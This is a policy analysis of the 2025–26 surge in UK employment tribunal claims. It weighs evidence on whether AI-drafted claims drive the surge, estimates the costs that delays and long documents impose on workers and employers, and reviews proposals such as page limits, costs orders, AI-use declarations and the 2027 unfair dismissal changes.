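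The timing of the rise in claims suggests that AI may not be the only cause. Workers had had ChatGPT for more than two years by March 2025, yet on the revised figures the tribunals were still receiving fewer single claims than before the pandemic. Claims then rose by 39% in a year. AI could have contributed, since chatbots improved and more people used them over that period, and employers' lawyers began to describe AI drafting as common during 2025.

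**Job losses.** Claims rose during the recession of 2009 and the redundancies of 2020, before chatbots were widely used. The latest rise looks different. Clarke told the user group that it included more complex cases, whereas the 2020 surge had leaned towards shorter claims. According to Peninsula, 51% of new claims in early 2026 included unfair dismissal. The ministry's figures imply almost exactly the same proportion a year earlier, and a wave of dismissals should have raised it. Job losses may still account for part of the increase, because some people who lose a job too soon to claim unfair dismissal allege discrimination instead.

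Herrington Carmichael expects more claims as employees learn about their rights, particularly on disability discrimination, and mentions the media's role. Pinsent Masons studied claims against 27 of its clients and found a noticeable increase in those linked to neurodivergence, which covers conditions such as autism and ADHD. Pinsent Masons' *Acas delays, neurodivergence and AI driving rise in ET claims* also blames an under-resourced Acas and AI. Greater awareness fits the official figures fairly well, since disability discrimination rose from 13% to 16% of complaints in a year. But its effect is hard to separate from that of AI, because people now also learn about their rights from chatbots.

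The Employment Rights Act 2025's longer time limits and main dismissal changes came too late to raise claims directly in the year to March 2026. The Act was widely publicised, though, and some workers may have thought its protections already applied. According to Osborne Clarke's *Employment and pensions*, the government expects the Act to bring Acas and the tribunals 17% more cases. To explain that year's rise in claims, publicity alone would have had to increase them by more than twice that percentage.

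None of these explanations easily accounts for a 39% rise. AI could plausibly explain part of it, perhaps a large part, but the evidence for that is mostly that the other explanations fall short.

### Does AI make claims longer and slower to decide?

This point has better sources, since judges and lawyers on both sides make it. DAC Beachcroft, which defends employers, says claims need longer hearings because litigants in person write lengthy submissions, often with AI. Jackson, who acts for employees, describes decent, winnable claims buried in overcomplicated language. Would-be clients also come to her believing in rights that the tribunals cannot enforce, such as the right to have an employer answer a data subject access request, which is a request for the personal information it holds about them.

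Jackson competes with chatbots for clients, and employers' lawyers benefit when employers are worried. Still, claimants' and employers' lawyers seldom agree about what is wrong with the tribunals, so their agreement here makes their view somewhat more credible. Sir Geoffrey Vos's more favourable view came from the civil courts.

The official figures only partly support this. If Bass's kitchen-sink claims had become typical, the number of legal complaints per claim should have risen, but it fell slightly. However, that count would miss a lot of repetition. Irish Legal News cites a case from The Economist in which an NHS employee used the chatbot Grok to prepare a 282-page grievance containing 67 separate complaints. If all 67 were about disability discrimination, the ministry would count them as one.

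Claims had also been growing more complex for years. The open track's share of claims took ten to fifteen years to double, and chatbots were available for only the last three of those years. Open-track cases need longer hearings, which would slow the tribunals even if no claimant used AI.

In 2025/26, judges sat for about as many days as in the year before but finished fewer claims, so the average sitting time per disposal rose by between 11% and 18%, depending on the estimate of sitting days. That increase is roughly the most hearing time AI could have added, and part of it came from the heavier mix of cases and from hearings that collapsed for lack of a judge.

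AI may have added more to the work outside hearings, which the sitting figures don't include. Raconteur's *GenAI drafted grievances are clogging up employment tribunals* describes claimants who send several emails a day to the tribunal and the other side, often raising new issues, and who try to write to judges directly. Someone has to read each message in case it contains a real application. Walker's remark about correspondence in Scotland suggests the same, but neither source gives a number.

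AI explains only part of the backlog, even if chatbots caused the whole increase in claims and the whole fall in disposals in 2025/26. Without them, claims and disposals would have matched the previous year's, and the tribunals would still have ended 2025/26 with about 47,000 open single claims instead of 64,000.

### Does AI drive interim relief applications?

The evidence that AI is to blame is strongest here. The presidents had at least a rough count, and the increase is so steep that job losses or a shift towards more complex claims could hardly explain it. Parliament had not recently widened the remedy either.

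Even so, the count covers applications, and the link to AI comes from judges who recognised its style. Chambers 42BR reads the presidents as saying that AI caused the spike only "in part". That seems right, because the longer queue also gives workers a reason to apply.

### Other tribunals and other countries

People appealing against a benefits decision can use the same chatbots as people suing an employer. If AI encourages claims in general, cases should be rising in other tribunals too. The Ministry of Justice figures for April to June 2026 show no general rise across tribunals.

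| Type of case | Received, April–June 2026 | Change in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Social security and child support | 46,000 | +55% |
| Employment, single claims | 14,000 | +28% |
| Special educational needs | 8,800 | +22% |
| Employment, multiple claims | 11,000 | −19% |
| Immigration and asylum | 22,000 | −21% |

Neither the top nor the bottom of this table is good evidence of whether AI is responsible. In most of these tribunals people appeal against decisions by public bodies, so the number of appeals depends heavily on how many decisions those bodies make. Immigration appeals rose steeply from late 2023 because the Home Office was working through old asylum claims, and the recent fall follows that surge. Immigration appellants also generally pay a fee. The drop in multiple claims is even weaker evidence, since all 11,000 came in 500 groups and claims against one large employer can change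 the total.

A single cause can't easily explain the social security figures, because they vary so much between benefits. Appeals rose by 48% for universal credit, 52% for personal independence payment and 187% for disability living allowance, though all these appellants had access to the same chatbots. To look for an AI effect, a researcher would need the number of appeals for every 100 refusals. If refusals had also risen by 55%, people would be no more likely to appeal than before.

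Appellants won 60% of the social security cases decided at a hearing, the same as a year earlier. If many of these had been weak, chatbot-written appeals, the rate should have fallen. But it is too soon to draw much from this. Appeals took 37 weeks on average, so many of those decided in the spring of 2026 had begun before the steep rise.

The Employment Appeal Tribunal (EAT) received 1,800 appeals in 2025/26, 4% more than the year before. The employment tribunals disposed of 12% fewer single claims, so there were roughly 18% more appeals per disposal. This is consistent with losing claimants finding it easier to write an appeal. The comparison is crude because many disposals are settlements and withdrawals that nobody would appeal. HM Courts & Tribunals Service is also reviewing the EAT figures.

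Rises abroad are more interesting because British job losses and legislation cannot explain them. Australia's Fair Work Commission, which handles workplace disputes, says AI-assisted claims helped to increase its workload by 70% in three years (The Next Web, *Australia's workplace tribunal says AI-assisted claims have helped drive a 70% workload*). In Ireland, an employment law expert suggested that AI could be contributing to a rise in complaints to the Workplace Relations Commission (The Irish Times, *AI tools make it 'quicker and easier' to submit worker grievance claims*, 2026).

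Chris Schmitz of the Hertie School, with Lewis Hammond and Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI, found 84 such cases in 11 countries, including surges in information requests, planning objections and civil court claims. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications*, a public body or a credible observer had attributed each surge to AI. The collection shows that officials in many places attribute surges to AI, but not how often they are right or how many similar services had no surge.

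For *Generative complaints*, Rosenbaum used freedom of information requests to get three years of monthly figures from a dozen bodies that investigate complaints from the public, including the Financial Ombudsman Service. The figures varied from month to month but broadly rose. Staff had anecdotes about AI, much like the employment judges, but none of the bodies seemed to have formally analysed its role.

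### What would settle the question in Britain

The easiest step would be to ask claimants whether they used AI. Australia's Fair Work Commission plans to add a section on generative AI use to all its forms, and HM Courts & Tribunals Service could add a similar question to the ET1. Some people would hide their use of AI, and others would not know whether a spelling checker counted, but even imperfect answers would be better than judges' guesses based on writing style.

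People who used AI might have claimed without it, though. Suppose that half of the 50,000 single claims in 2025/26 came from people who had used a chatbot. If four in five of those 25,000 would have claimed anyway, AI led to 5,000 of that year's 14,000 extra claims. If only half would have, it led to 12,500. Researchers could survey people who contact Acas about what they used, when they used it and what they would have done without it. The survey should include those who never went on to file a claim.

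The ministry's suspended figures on representation would provide an easier check. If chatbots caused most of the rise, claims from people without lawyers should have grown much faster than claims that solicitors or unions prepared. Similar growth in both would suggest another cause, such as more disputes at work.

To find out whether AI makes claims longer, researchers could compare recent claim forms with any that survive from before November 2022. They could count the words and look for expressions that chatbots use unusually often. Across thousands of forms, this could give a fair estimate of how much of the text came from AI, though it would not reliably show whether a particular claim was AI-drafted. Researchers would have to compare claims of the same type, such as disability claims with disability claims, or the growth of the open track would look like an effect of AI.

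The time judges spend on reading and paperwork is the hardest part to measure. A few tribunal offices could record those hours for several hundred claims, along with the type of claim, the number of pages and whether the claimant used AI.

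## What delays and long documents cost workers and employers

In April 2026 the employment tribunals took an average of 59.6 weeks to finish a claim. In May the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that the London South tribunal in Croydon had scheduled a fairly simple three-day case, filed at the end of 2025, for January 2030.

### Why the average is so much shorter than the longest waits

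The average comes from HMCTS, which measures the time from receiving a claim to disposing of it, for single claims and lead cases together. A year earlier it was 47.1 weeks. The insurer ARAG publicised the difference as an increase of nearly three months, but the figure varies a lot from month to month. It fell to 43.4 weeks in December 2025, while the queue grew by about 2,500 cases. The monthly figures for 2025/26 averaged about 49 weeks. April's figure was the highest in 13 months. It is unclear whether the rise continued, because HMCTS left the measure out of its September edition.

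Many claims end early in a settlement or withdrawal, which brings down the average time to close a claim. Suppose a tribunal closes ten claims in a month. Seven end after 30 weeks because the worker settles or withdraws, two end with short hearings after 80 weeks, and one ends with a long discrimination hearing after 230 weeks. The average is 60 weeks, but one claimant waited almost four and a half years.

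The average also leaves out everyone still waiting, so the Croydon case won't count until it ends, perhaps in 2030. The Ministry of Justice figures for April to June 2026 are a better guide for new claimants. At that quarter's pace, the tribunals would need nearly three years to clear the queue.

No official series shows waits by region, but Judge Barry Clarke asks his regional judges how far ahead they are listing hearings. In October 2025, according to the Employment Tribunals minutes, most regions were listing one- and two-day hearings no later than June 2026. London South was listing them for the first half of 2027, and three- to five-day hearings for the second half.

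Five months later, London South was listing two-day hearings for early 2028, according to Herrington Carmichael, and didlaw expected a five-day hearing there in 2029. The date for a five-day hearing was now at least a year later.

Waits were shorter in Wales, Scotland and northern England. They also varied within regions. In the South East, Reading and Watford were listing many hearings for 2028, while Norwich and Bury St Edmunds could hear cases sooner.

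Going by the March dates, the hypothetical warehouse worker might get a two-day hearing in early 2028 if she lived in Croydon and claimed only unfair dismissal. If she also kept the whistleblowing allegation that the chatbot drafted based on her remark about the fire exit, she might need five days and wait until 2029.

### What waiting does to a worker's case

Julie (a pseudonym used by the Bureau), a 66-year-old former mental health nurse, filed a claim against an NHS trust in 2024. She said managers had bullied her out of her job after she reported bullying on behalf of colleagues. Two years later she still had no date for a final hearing. The tribunal had cancelled a preliminary hearing, and the trust had applied to have her case struck out, asked for a deposit and refused mediation by a judge. She has no lawyer, and her bundle has passed 1,000 pages. She said some days she wanted to "burn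 it all".

Solicitors told the Work Rights Centre, the charity behind the May 2026 report on the tribunals, that clients had withdrawn claims because they could not take any more. Markovich (2026) says in *Scaling Justice* that most dismissed claims fail because claimants disengage from a slow and complex process. But Markovich is arguing for legal technology as a remedy, and claimants may also disengage because their claims are weak.

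Waiting also damages the evidence. By 2029 the manager who held the warehouse worker's ten-minute meeting may have left, and everyone may have forgotten why a colleague got only a warning for stealing. In a case against the clothes shop Moss Bros, so many witnesses had left the company that the judge decided a fair trial was impossible and struck it out. A lawyer quoted by HRreview has a client who was dismissed in 2024 and is unlikely to get a final hearing before 2028.

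A worker who wins after a long delay may find nothing left to collect. Ruth Neil, a solicitor at the Work Rights Centre, told Labour Hub that delay gives unscrupulous employers time to move assets or put the company into liquidation. Many successful claimants struggled to get paid even before the backlog grew.

Migrant workers may have to leave Britain before their claims are heard. A seasonal farm worker's visa lasts six months, less than half the average time tribunals took to close a case in April 2026. From 2022 to 2025 the Foreign Office received 197 requests from people who wanted to give evidence to a tribunal by video from abroad, and none succeeded. More than 30,000 people a year come to Britain on the seasonal visa, yet the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Seasonal workers find no hope in employment tribunals* (2024) found only two known to have brought a claim. Fear of losing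 work or not knowing the law may explain much of that, but workers also have little reason to bring a claim if they expect to be abroad when it is heard.

Workers who can afford a lawyer may pay twice for the same hearing, because the lawyer charges for the time set aside even when the tribunal cancels at the last minute.

The barrister and Labour peer John Hendy calls the delays "just as much a denial of access to justice" as the fees introduced in 2013. The fees stopped people from filing, but claims have kept rising as the queue has grown, so delay seems to harm workers mostly after they file.

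### How long claims hold up short ones

A worker with a one-page claim for unpaid wages needs time from the same judges who read the 12-page claims. The law firm Mishcon de Reya gives the example of someone denied £100 for a shift in January 2026 to show how out of proportion the wait can be to the loss.

George Foxwell, the regional judge for the South East, told tribunal users in October 2025 that the region heard 500 to 600 cases a month, and that about a third of the hearings were for case management. If long documents added half an hour to each of 180 such hearings, judges would lose 90 hours a month, enough for 15 one-day wage claims at six hours a day. The half-hour is a guess, because nobody has timed the difference.

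A solicitor told the Work Rights Centre that AI produces "reams and reams of things to read", and that people without legal training struggle to tell which parts matter. The University of Cambridge, whose researchers represent neither workers nor employers, says litigants in person who use AI often flood the system with irrelevant documents.

Judges in other courts have the same complaint. In minutes published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2026), the Administrative Court in the North, which hears challenges to decisions by public bodies, recorded growing pressure on its judges, lawyers and staff. One judge had dealt with 40 cases in a fortnight in London and Manchester. None of the claimants had a lawyer, and many, if not all, had clearly used AI.

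Shorter hearings get earlier listing dates because a tribunal can fit a one-day hearing into a gap too short for a ten-day case. Beatrice Young, a solicitor at didlaw, therefore tells people bringing their own claims, "with or without AI", that a simpler claim gets heard sooner. She adds that extra allegations rarely improve the chance of winning or increase the award.

### Taking the offer or waiting

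Suppose the warehouse worker has a 50% chance of winning £12,000. Her claim is worth £6,000 on average, and she would have to wait until 2028 for the result. If her employer offers £6,000 through Acas, she would do well to take it. But a chatbot given only her side might estimate a 90% chance of winning £30,000. That would make her claim worth £27,000, and the offer would look insulting.

Employers' lawyers say such refusals are common, though nobody has counted them. Love, Jackson and Russell (2026), who work for Mills & Reeve and were writing for universities as employers, add in *The democratisation of employment law* that AI is much less helpful on how long a claim will take, how stressful it will be and how likely it is to succeed. They also find that both sides now take formal positions early, and that some claimants expect a written reply to every line when a conversation might have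 settled the matter.

Delay pushes many workers to settle for less. The lawyer quoted by HRreview said many employers have become "far more bullish" because they know a judge won't look at the case for years. A solicitor told the Work Rights Centre about severely depressed clients who settle for much less than they would hope to get from a tribunal. If the employer offered the warehouse worker £1,000, it would be sensible for a chatbot to advise her to refuse.

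A long claim drafted by a chatbot can also raise the settlement an employer offers, even when the worker's case is weak, because the claim costs more to answer. Ella Bond of the law firm Harper James told HRreview that employers facing speculative claims have to weigh the cost of a defence against early settlement. If defending a hopeless claim would cost an employer £10,000 that it could not expect to recover, settling for £3,000 would save it £7,000.

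Young advises claimants to think hard about any good offer, and says litigation will be worthwhile "only in rare cases". Her firm acts for employees, so it has no reason to protect employers, but it earns fees from negotiating settlements.

### A long grievance reaches the HR desk

Suppose a forklift driver at the same warehouse believes his manager gives him the worst shifts because of his bad back. He asks a chatbot to write a grievance, and human resources (HR) receives 6,000 words containing 25 allegations, only five of which are distinct.

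Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, says employers still have to consider and address each point, even where the claims lack merit. In Wales HR Network's *The Rise of AI-Generated Grievances* (2026), the employment lawyer Owen John suggests meeting the employee early to ask what the problem is and what they want done about it. The driver might explain in 20 minutes that he wants fewer night shifts and a proper assessment of his back.

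Managers may find even that conversation difficult. In a survey of more than 900 HR and business professionals for WorkNest's *Seven in ten employers report rise in AI-assisted grievances*, only 12% were confident that their managers could handle complex grievances. WorkNest sells HR and legal support to employers.

Some employers now suggest a word or page limit for grievances, or ask staff to use a standard form, according to Freeths' *The rise of AI-generated workplace disputes*. Freeths accepts that complex complaints may need exceptions. An employer that refuses to read past the limit may also have to explain to a tribunal why it missed a real complaint.

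If the meeting fails and the driver files a claim, the employer has 28 days to respond. Its solicitor has to match the 25 allegations to legal claims, find the emails and witnesses for each, and check every case the driver cites. Penningtons' table of 46 false or misused citations shows how much work checking them can be. The letters also come faster, and the International Bar Association's *Strategies for managing the use of AI in employee disputes* describes litigants who send back lengthy replies within hours.

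The table estimates how much work the chatbot's version adds, compared with a one-page grievance that makes the same five complaints.

| Extra work | Assumption | Who does it | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and sorting the grievance | 3 hours instead of 30 minutes | HR | 2.5 |
| Investigating and answering the extra allegations | 20 allegations at an hour each | HR | 20 |
| Checking citations | 30 citations at 10 minutes each | Solicitor | 5 |
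| Dealing with extra emails | 30 emails at 10 minutes each | Solicitor | 5 |
| **Total** | | | **32.5** |

If HR time costs £30 an hour and the solicitor charges £250, the extra work costs £675 in HR time and £2,500 in legal fees, a total of £3,175. An early meeting that let HR treat the 20 extra allegations as five would save 15 hours but only £450. Settling the dispute before a solicitor gets involved would save much more.

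All these inputs are invented, because employers' lawyers have not published real ones. Love and colleagues call the cost to organisations "enormous", and Bond says long claims raise legal bills and take up management time, but neither gives a figure. Surveys mostly record impressions. For example, 52% of HR professionals told Irwin Mitchell that AI-drafted grievances were harder to resolve. The example also assumes that the driver would have complained anyway. If the chatbot prompted the grievance, all the time spent on it is extra. But the chatbot may have saved time if it helped him set out a muddled complaint clearly, which Love and colleagues accept can happen.

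Advertised posts for HR and industrial relations officers rose from 5,641 to 7,072 in six months, according to Business Quarter's *HR recruitment rises amid complex grievances* (2026). The consultancy Altum HR highlighted the rise amid concern about complex grievances, but employers were also preparing for the biggest changes to employment law in years, so the figures do not show how much of the rise was due to grievances.

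Delay costs employers money too, however long the claim is. HRreview reported in 2025 that one in four HR professionals said delays forced them to keep vacancies open or retain underperforming staff. Employers also lose witnesses. In an unfair dismissal case, the employer must prove its reason for the dismissal, so it may suffer more than the worker if the manager who made the decision has left.

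### Confidential documents in a public chatbot

The warehouse worker's best point is that a colleague who stole got only a warning. Suppose she had found his warning letter before her own disciplinary meeting and pasted it into a free chatbot to ask whether it helped her. She would have given a technology company a named person's disciplinary record.

Penningtons Manches Cooper says there is "a good chance" that a claimant who does this commits a data breach, a breach of confidentiality or both. If the employer found out only after dismissing her, it could not use the breach to justify the dismissal, because the breach was not its reason at the time. But the breach might reduce her compensation, because a tribunal can award less if the employer would have fairly dismissed her anyway (a "Polkey reduction").

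For example, if she earned £2,000 a month, an award of a year's lost pay would be £24,000. If the tribunal decided the employer would have discovered the letter and fairly dismissed her after three months, she would get £6,000 instead. Penningtons says only that the argument "might" work, and a tribunal could well think dismissal too harsh for someone trying to defend herself. She could have avoided most of the risk by leaving out the letter and asking what it means when an employer punishes two people differently for the same thing.

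Employers can make the same mistake by putting personal or confidential data into a free AI detector, which John warns against. He calls a detector the "obvious place to start" for an HR officer who suspects that a chatbot wrote a grievance, but the forklift driver's grievance would include details of his medical condition. The test would also achieve little because, according to John, the employer must deal with the complaint fairly whether a person or a chatbot wrote it.

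Employers' lawyers, including Pinsent Masons, also use AI. These tools could cut the ten hours of solicitor's time in the driver's case, though someone would still have to check the results. A worker could then use a free chatbot to answer the employer's AI-assisted reply the same evening, and a judge would have to read both documents.

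## September to December 2026: rulings, proposed page limits and new dismissal law

In September 2026 a case at the Employment Appeal Tribunal (EAT) drew attention to an extremely long AI-drafted document. A claimant named Hancox, who had no lawyer, was appealing against the decision to strike out his claim. He used ChatGPT to create a skeleton argument of 300 pages and about 132,000 words. A judge reading 250 words a minute would need almost nine hours to read it. Employment Cases Update's *practice and procedure* page lists the case as *Hancox v Kenneth Sutherland and Others*.

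An appeal against a strike-out rarely needs to be anywhere near that long. The EAT only has to decide whether the tribunal applied the right legal test, reached a conclusion that was open to it and gave adequate reasons. A few pages are usually enough to explain where the tribunal went wrong, but a chatbot given the whole case file can just as easily draft an appeal that reargues the whole dispute.

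The EAT ruled that people without lawyers must check what an AI tool produces, as lawyers must. The Divisional Court set out the lawyers' duty in *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), saying that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' free collection of judgments. The judgment dealt with two cases of actual or suspected AI use by lawyers. In one, the client had done the legal research himself, partly with AI, and his solicitor relied on it without checking, although 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist.

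Lord Justice Baker had already said much the same in a family case about litigants in person. But employment tribunals must follow the EAT on points of law, so their judges can now cite a ruling from their own system.

The ruling is harder to enforce against claimants than against lawyers. A court can report a careless solicitor to a regulator, which can end the solicitor's career. Claimants have no regulator, so judges can only order them to pay costs, strike out their claims or, in extreme cases, hold them in contempt of court. Checking citations also doesn't make documents shorter, since every case cited in a 300-page document could be genuine.

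### Five pages

Sir Colin Birss, who succeeded Sir Geoffrey Vos as Master of the Rolls on 1 November, wants to limit the length of written cases directly. In a speech to a conference of legal regulators a month before he took office, he suggested that people without lawyers should have perhaps five pages to explain their case and could attach as many exhibits as they liked (Rose, 2026, *Birss eyes page limit for litigants in person to state their case*). He called this an "incredibly simple" solution. He pointed out that the Supreme Court and the Court of Appeal already have page limits, while the lower courts, where most people represent themselves, generally have none, and said he proposed to do something about it.

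Birss did not want to discourage people from using AI. He said a lawyer would be far better than a chatbot, but many people using chatbots would never see a lawyer. He thought AI often helped them explain their case more clearly and make more relevant points. Vos held a similar view, and both men were speaking mainly from experience of the civil courts.

Five pages with as many words per page as Hancox's skeleton argument would hold about 2,200 words, which a judge could read in nine minutes. That would be ample for the hypothetical warehouse worker, who told the chatbot her whole story in five lines.

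The obvious way around a five-page limit is to submit argument as exhibits. Dr Ndikum, the medical manager who applied for interim relief in February, sent the tribunal a "judicial map" and a schedule of 90 alleged misrepresentations. A claimant could relabel documents like these as exhibits. The limit would work only if judges could refuse to read argument outside the five pages, and someone would still have to check the exhibits for it.

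A page limit on the ET1 claim form could also lead workers to leave out claims, and a tribunal generally decides only the claims in the form. A worker who leaves something out has to ask permission to add it later, and the other side can object that the time limit has passed. Ndikum had a similar problem with a disclosure that he had not clearly included in his claim form. A chatbot will cut twelve pages to five on request, but a worker who does not know the law can't tell whether it has removed something the claim needs. Applications to amend could then take up the time that tribunals save on reading.

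A page limit would therefore suit skeleton arguments and requests for reconsideration better than claim forms. By that stage the parties know the issues, and an omission does less harm. CX's 47 pages could be reduced to six arguments, which would easily have fitted into five pages.

As Master of the Rolls, Birss heads civil justice, but he cannot impose the limit on employment tribunals, which have their own rules and presidents. The presidents, Judges Clarke and Walker, could adopt the idea, though in their June guidance on interim relief they left limits to the judge in each case.

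### Making claimants pay for long documents

Sir Robert Buckland, a former Lord Chancellor, would rather use costs orders. *UK judges urged to apply costs regime to limit AI slop litigation* (So, 2026) reported his speech to a conference on costs law in September. He argued that having to pay a lawyer to produce the pages used to limit long-windedness, that AI had removed that limit, and that costs orders could replace it.

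He did not want new rules for AI. The civil courts can already penalise unreasonable conduct, and he wanted them to make clear that "AI-generated conduct is still conduct". He suggested that courts tell people at the start of a case that they may use AI but must check the facts and authorities and remove anything irrelevant or repetitive. Courts would also warn them that unreasonable expense caused by AI could count against them in costs.

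Buckland also distinguished between a person who honestly believes what a chatbot told them and a person who keeps relying on a case after learning that it does not exist. He thought the first might just need education. The claimant in Penningtons' account, who apologised for his false citations in a document that contained another, is closer to the second.

Buckland was talking about the civil courts. In employment tribunals, where each side normally pays its own costs, the rules require a judge to consider a costs order in two main situations:

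- a party or their representative has acted vexatiously, abusively, disruptively or otherwise unreasonably, either in bringing the case or in how they ran it
- the claim or the defence never had a reasonable prospect of success

A judge can also order costs when someone breaches a tribunal order or gets a hearing postponed. When any of these conditions is met, the judge still has to decide whether an order is appropriate and how much it should be, and can take into account what the person can afford. The tribunal can award up to £20,000 without a detailed assessment of the bill.

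Employment tribunals had therefore reached Buckland's position on AI before he argued for it. In Mrs Chanda's claim against Royal Mail in 2025, the tribunal treated false citations as unreasonable conduct whether or not AI had produced them. Judges also make some allowance for inexperience. In *AQ Ltd v Holden* (2012), the EAT said that tribunals should not judge a litigant in person by the standards of a professional representative. Hancox does not remove that allowance, so a claimant with a duty to check citations may still avoid a costs order for an honest first mistake.

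Employers often stand to lose money by applying for costs. Suppose that, in the case of the forklift driver whose AI-drafted grievance turned into a claim, checking his citations and answering his emails took ten extra hours of a solicitor's time, or £2,500. Applying for costs might take another four hours, or £1,000. With a one-in-three chance of success, the application would recover about £830 on average, so the employer would lose about £170 even if the driver could pay. The application would also take up more of a judge's time.

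A costs order comes after everyone has read the documents, so it saves time only if it deters later claimants, who may be writing at home with a free chatbot and may never have heard of costs orders. Buckland's early warning would help, and HM Courts & Tribunals Service could print one on the ET1. But a warning also reaches people with good claims. When the tribunals charged fees, having to pay £390 was enough to keep most people with wage claims away. A small risk of having to pay thousands could frighten some of the same people.

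Deposit orders have the advantage of coming earlier. A judge who thinks an allegation has little reasonable prospect of success can require the claimant to pay a deposit of up to £1,000 to continue with it. If the claimant continues and loses for substantially the reasons the judge gave, the tribunal treats her as having acted unreasonably, which exposes her to costs. The judge in the mouldy cheese case made such an order. The claimant learns from the order that a judge considers the allegation weak, a warning her chatbot failed to give. But a judge still has to hold a hearing and work out what the allegation is before making the order.

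Courts can also award costs to the person who used AI. *Court allows successful LiPs to recover cost of AI legal research tool* (Rose, 2026) reported that in November 2026 a High Court judge let successful litigants in person recover £1,488 they had spent on a subscription to an AI legal research tool. The decision treats a specialist research tool as a normal expense of running a case. Few employment claimants will benefit, since tribunals rarely award costs to winners. The subscription also cost more than the 2013 median award of £900 for unpaid wages, so workers with small claims will probably stay with free chatbots.

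### Declaring the use of AI

The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts of England and Wales, has concentrated on whether people should have to disclose using AI. In July 2026 it said it was working towards requiring transparency about AI in expert evidence. For other documents, it saw no need for lawyers to disclose AI use as long as a lawyer took professional responsibility for the contents. Rose reported that Birss supported this approach.

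The Council reasons that a judge does not need to know how a lawyer drafted an argument if the lawyer takes responsibility for it. Evidence is different because its value depends on whose words and opinions it contains.

According to Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements*, lawyers object that it is unclear what counts as AI "influencing" a witness's evidence, and think that even routine preparation and research might qualify. The warehouse worker, for example, might ask a chatbot what a witness statement should contain, write her own, have the chatbot correct the spelling, and then let it rewrite the paragraph about the meeting. Only the rewrite clearly changes her evidence, but the chatbot's first answer may have led her to mention the fire exit, which she would otherwise have left out.

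The reasoning about professional responsibility also does not apply to people without a lawyer. The Council has acknowledged that they raise "distinct and evolving challenges" and was looking at them separately. A judge could ask a litigant in person to declare AI use, but most of the problems in employment claims would remain. In CX's case the judge could already recognise AI use from the style, and a declaration would not have shortened the 47 pages. Declarations would be more useful for witness statements. In *Kaloudi Tsikni* the tribunal could question a witness again in her own language because it knew she had used ChatGPT.

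The Council's recommendations do not bind the employment tribunals. They concern courts that use the Civil Procedure Rules, while the tribunals have their own rules, made by a different committee. The tribunals also cover Scotland, which has its own civil courts. The tribunals' rule committee could adopt similar rules, or their two presidents could issue similar guidance.

### New forms, new tracks and a timeline

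Employment lawyers have suggested changes that would help a judge find the legal claim sooner, including a redesigned claim form, separate tracks for different kinds of case, and an AI tool that turns a claimant's narrative into a timeline.

The present ET1 has tick boxes for each type of claim, a space for details and an option to attach a longer document. An unsure worker tends to tick too many boxes and then attach the twelve pages. A better form could ask short factual questions. For example, it could ask the warehouse worker what reason her employer gave, whether she believes it, and what she thinks the real reason was. If she answered that her manager honestly but wrongly thought she was a thief, she would not be bringing a whistleblowing claim, and the tribunal could keep her case off the open track.

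A timeline tool would do some of the sorting after the claimant has written their story. From the five lines that the warehouse worker typed, it might produce this:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2025 | The employer caught a colleague on her shift stealing and gave him a warning |
| January 2026 | She told her manager that pallets were blocking a fire exit |
| 2 March 2026 | A ten-minute meeting about stolen headphones. The employer would not show her the CCTV and dismissed her |
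| Still owed | One week's holiday pay |

A judge can read that in seconds, and the employer can say which lines it disputes. The tool would use AI for a narrow task, and the claimant could check the result because she knows what happened and when. She is much less able to check a paragraph about section 103A of the Employment Rights Act.

The order of events can still mislead. Listing the fire exit just above the dismissal makes the two look connected, though the timeline contains no evidence that they are. Someone could also lose a claim if a tool dropped a date without warning, especially in a discrimination case where a series of small incidents matters. The tribunals would need to let both sides correct the timeline and keep the original account. They would also have to decide who is responsible when a tool they had told people to use makes a mistake.

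The most contentious proposal, reported by the law firm Withers, is to separate out the claims that take up the most tribunal time and make the loser pay the costs. This would give both sides a strong reason to drop weak points before a ten-day hearing. But these claims are mostly about discrimination and whistleblowing, and a worker who lost to a large employer could owe more than her annual salary. The Supreme Court found in 2017 that charging higher fees for complex claims indirectly discriminated against women. A costs rule for the same claims would be open to the same challenge, and the sums would be far larger than the earlier £1,200 fee.

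### More judges, but few extra days

The government has responded to the backlog mainly by paying for hearings and recruiting judges. It funded 34,591 sitting days for 2026/27. In 2025/26, the tribunals disposed of about three claims for every four sitting days. At that rate, the funded days would be enough to dispose of about 26,000 claims if all were used. In the spring of 2026, the tribunals were receiving 14,000 single claims a quarter, a rate of 56,000 a year.

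The recruitment competition for 55 full-time judges would add little capacity unless ministers fund more sitting days. Judges sat for 33,787 days in 2024/25, and the 2026/27 allocation leaves room for about 800 more, which is the work of four full-time judges sitting 200 days a year. The other 51 would mostly replace judges who retire and part-time judges whom the tribunals now pay by the day. If ministers funded 200 extra days for each of the 55, the new judges would provide 11,000 days a year and finish roughly 8,000 claims.

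That replacement would still have some value, although the backlog would keep growing. A salaried judge can follow a case from the first hearing onwards and do the reading and letter-writing that the sitting figures leave out. The tribunals would also leave fewer funded days unused than they otherwise would. In 2024/25 they left about 1,800 unused.

The longest queues are in London and the South East, where the tribunals find it hardest to recruit. Video hearings help because a judge who lives in Leeds can hear a case from Croydon. The presidents' June guidance already made video the normal format for interim relief.

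Hearing cases by video does not add judge time. If a judge in Cardiff spends a week on a Croydon case, a claimant in Wales waits a week longer, which is fair when the Croydon claimant has already waited two years longer than the Welsh one. Video works best for short hearings and case management. A ten-day discrimination hearing with a long bundle is harder to run by video, particularly for a claimant with no lawyer, one laptop and nowhere quiet to sit.

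### What changes in January 2027

The Employment Rights Act 2025 gives more employees the right to claim unfair dismissal while the tribunals are still working through their backlog. From 1 January 2027, an employee needs six months' service, instead of two years, to claim ordinary unfair dismissal. The Act also removes the cap on compensation for unfair dismissal.

The longer time limit for bringing claims started earlier, on 1 October 2026. Several dates therefore matter, sometimes to the day. The table shows how they apply to an unfair dismissal claim, leaving out any extra time for conciliation.

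| Date of dismissal | Service needed | Last day to file | Cap on compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2026 | Two years | 29 December 2026 | Yes |
| 1 October 2026 | Two years | 31 March 2027 | Yes |
| 31 December 2026 | Two years | 30 June 2027 | Yes |
| 1 January 2027 | Six months | 30 June 2027 | No |

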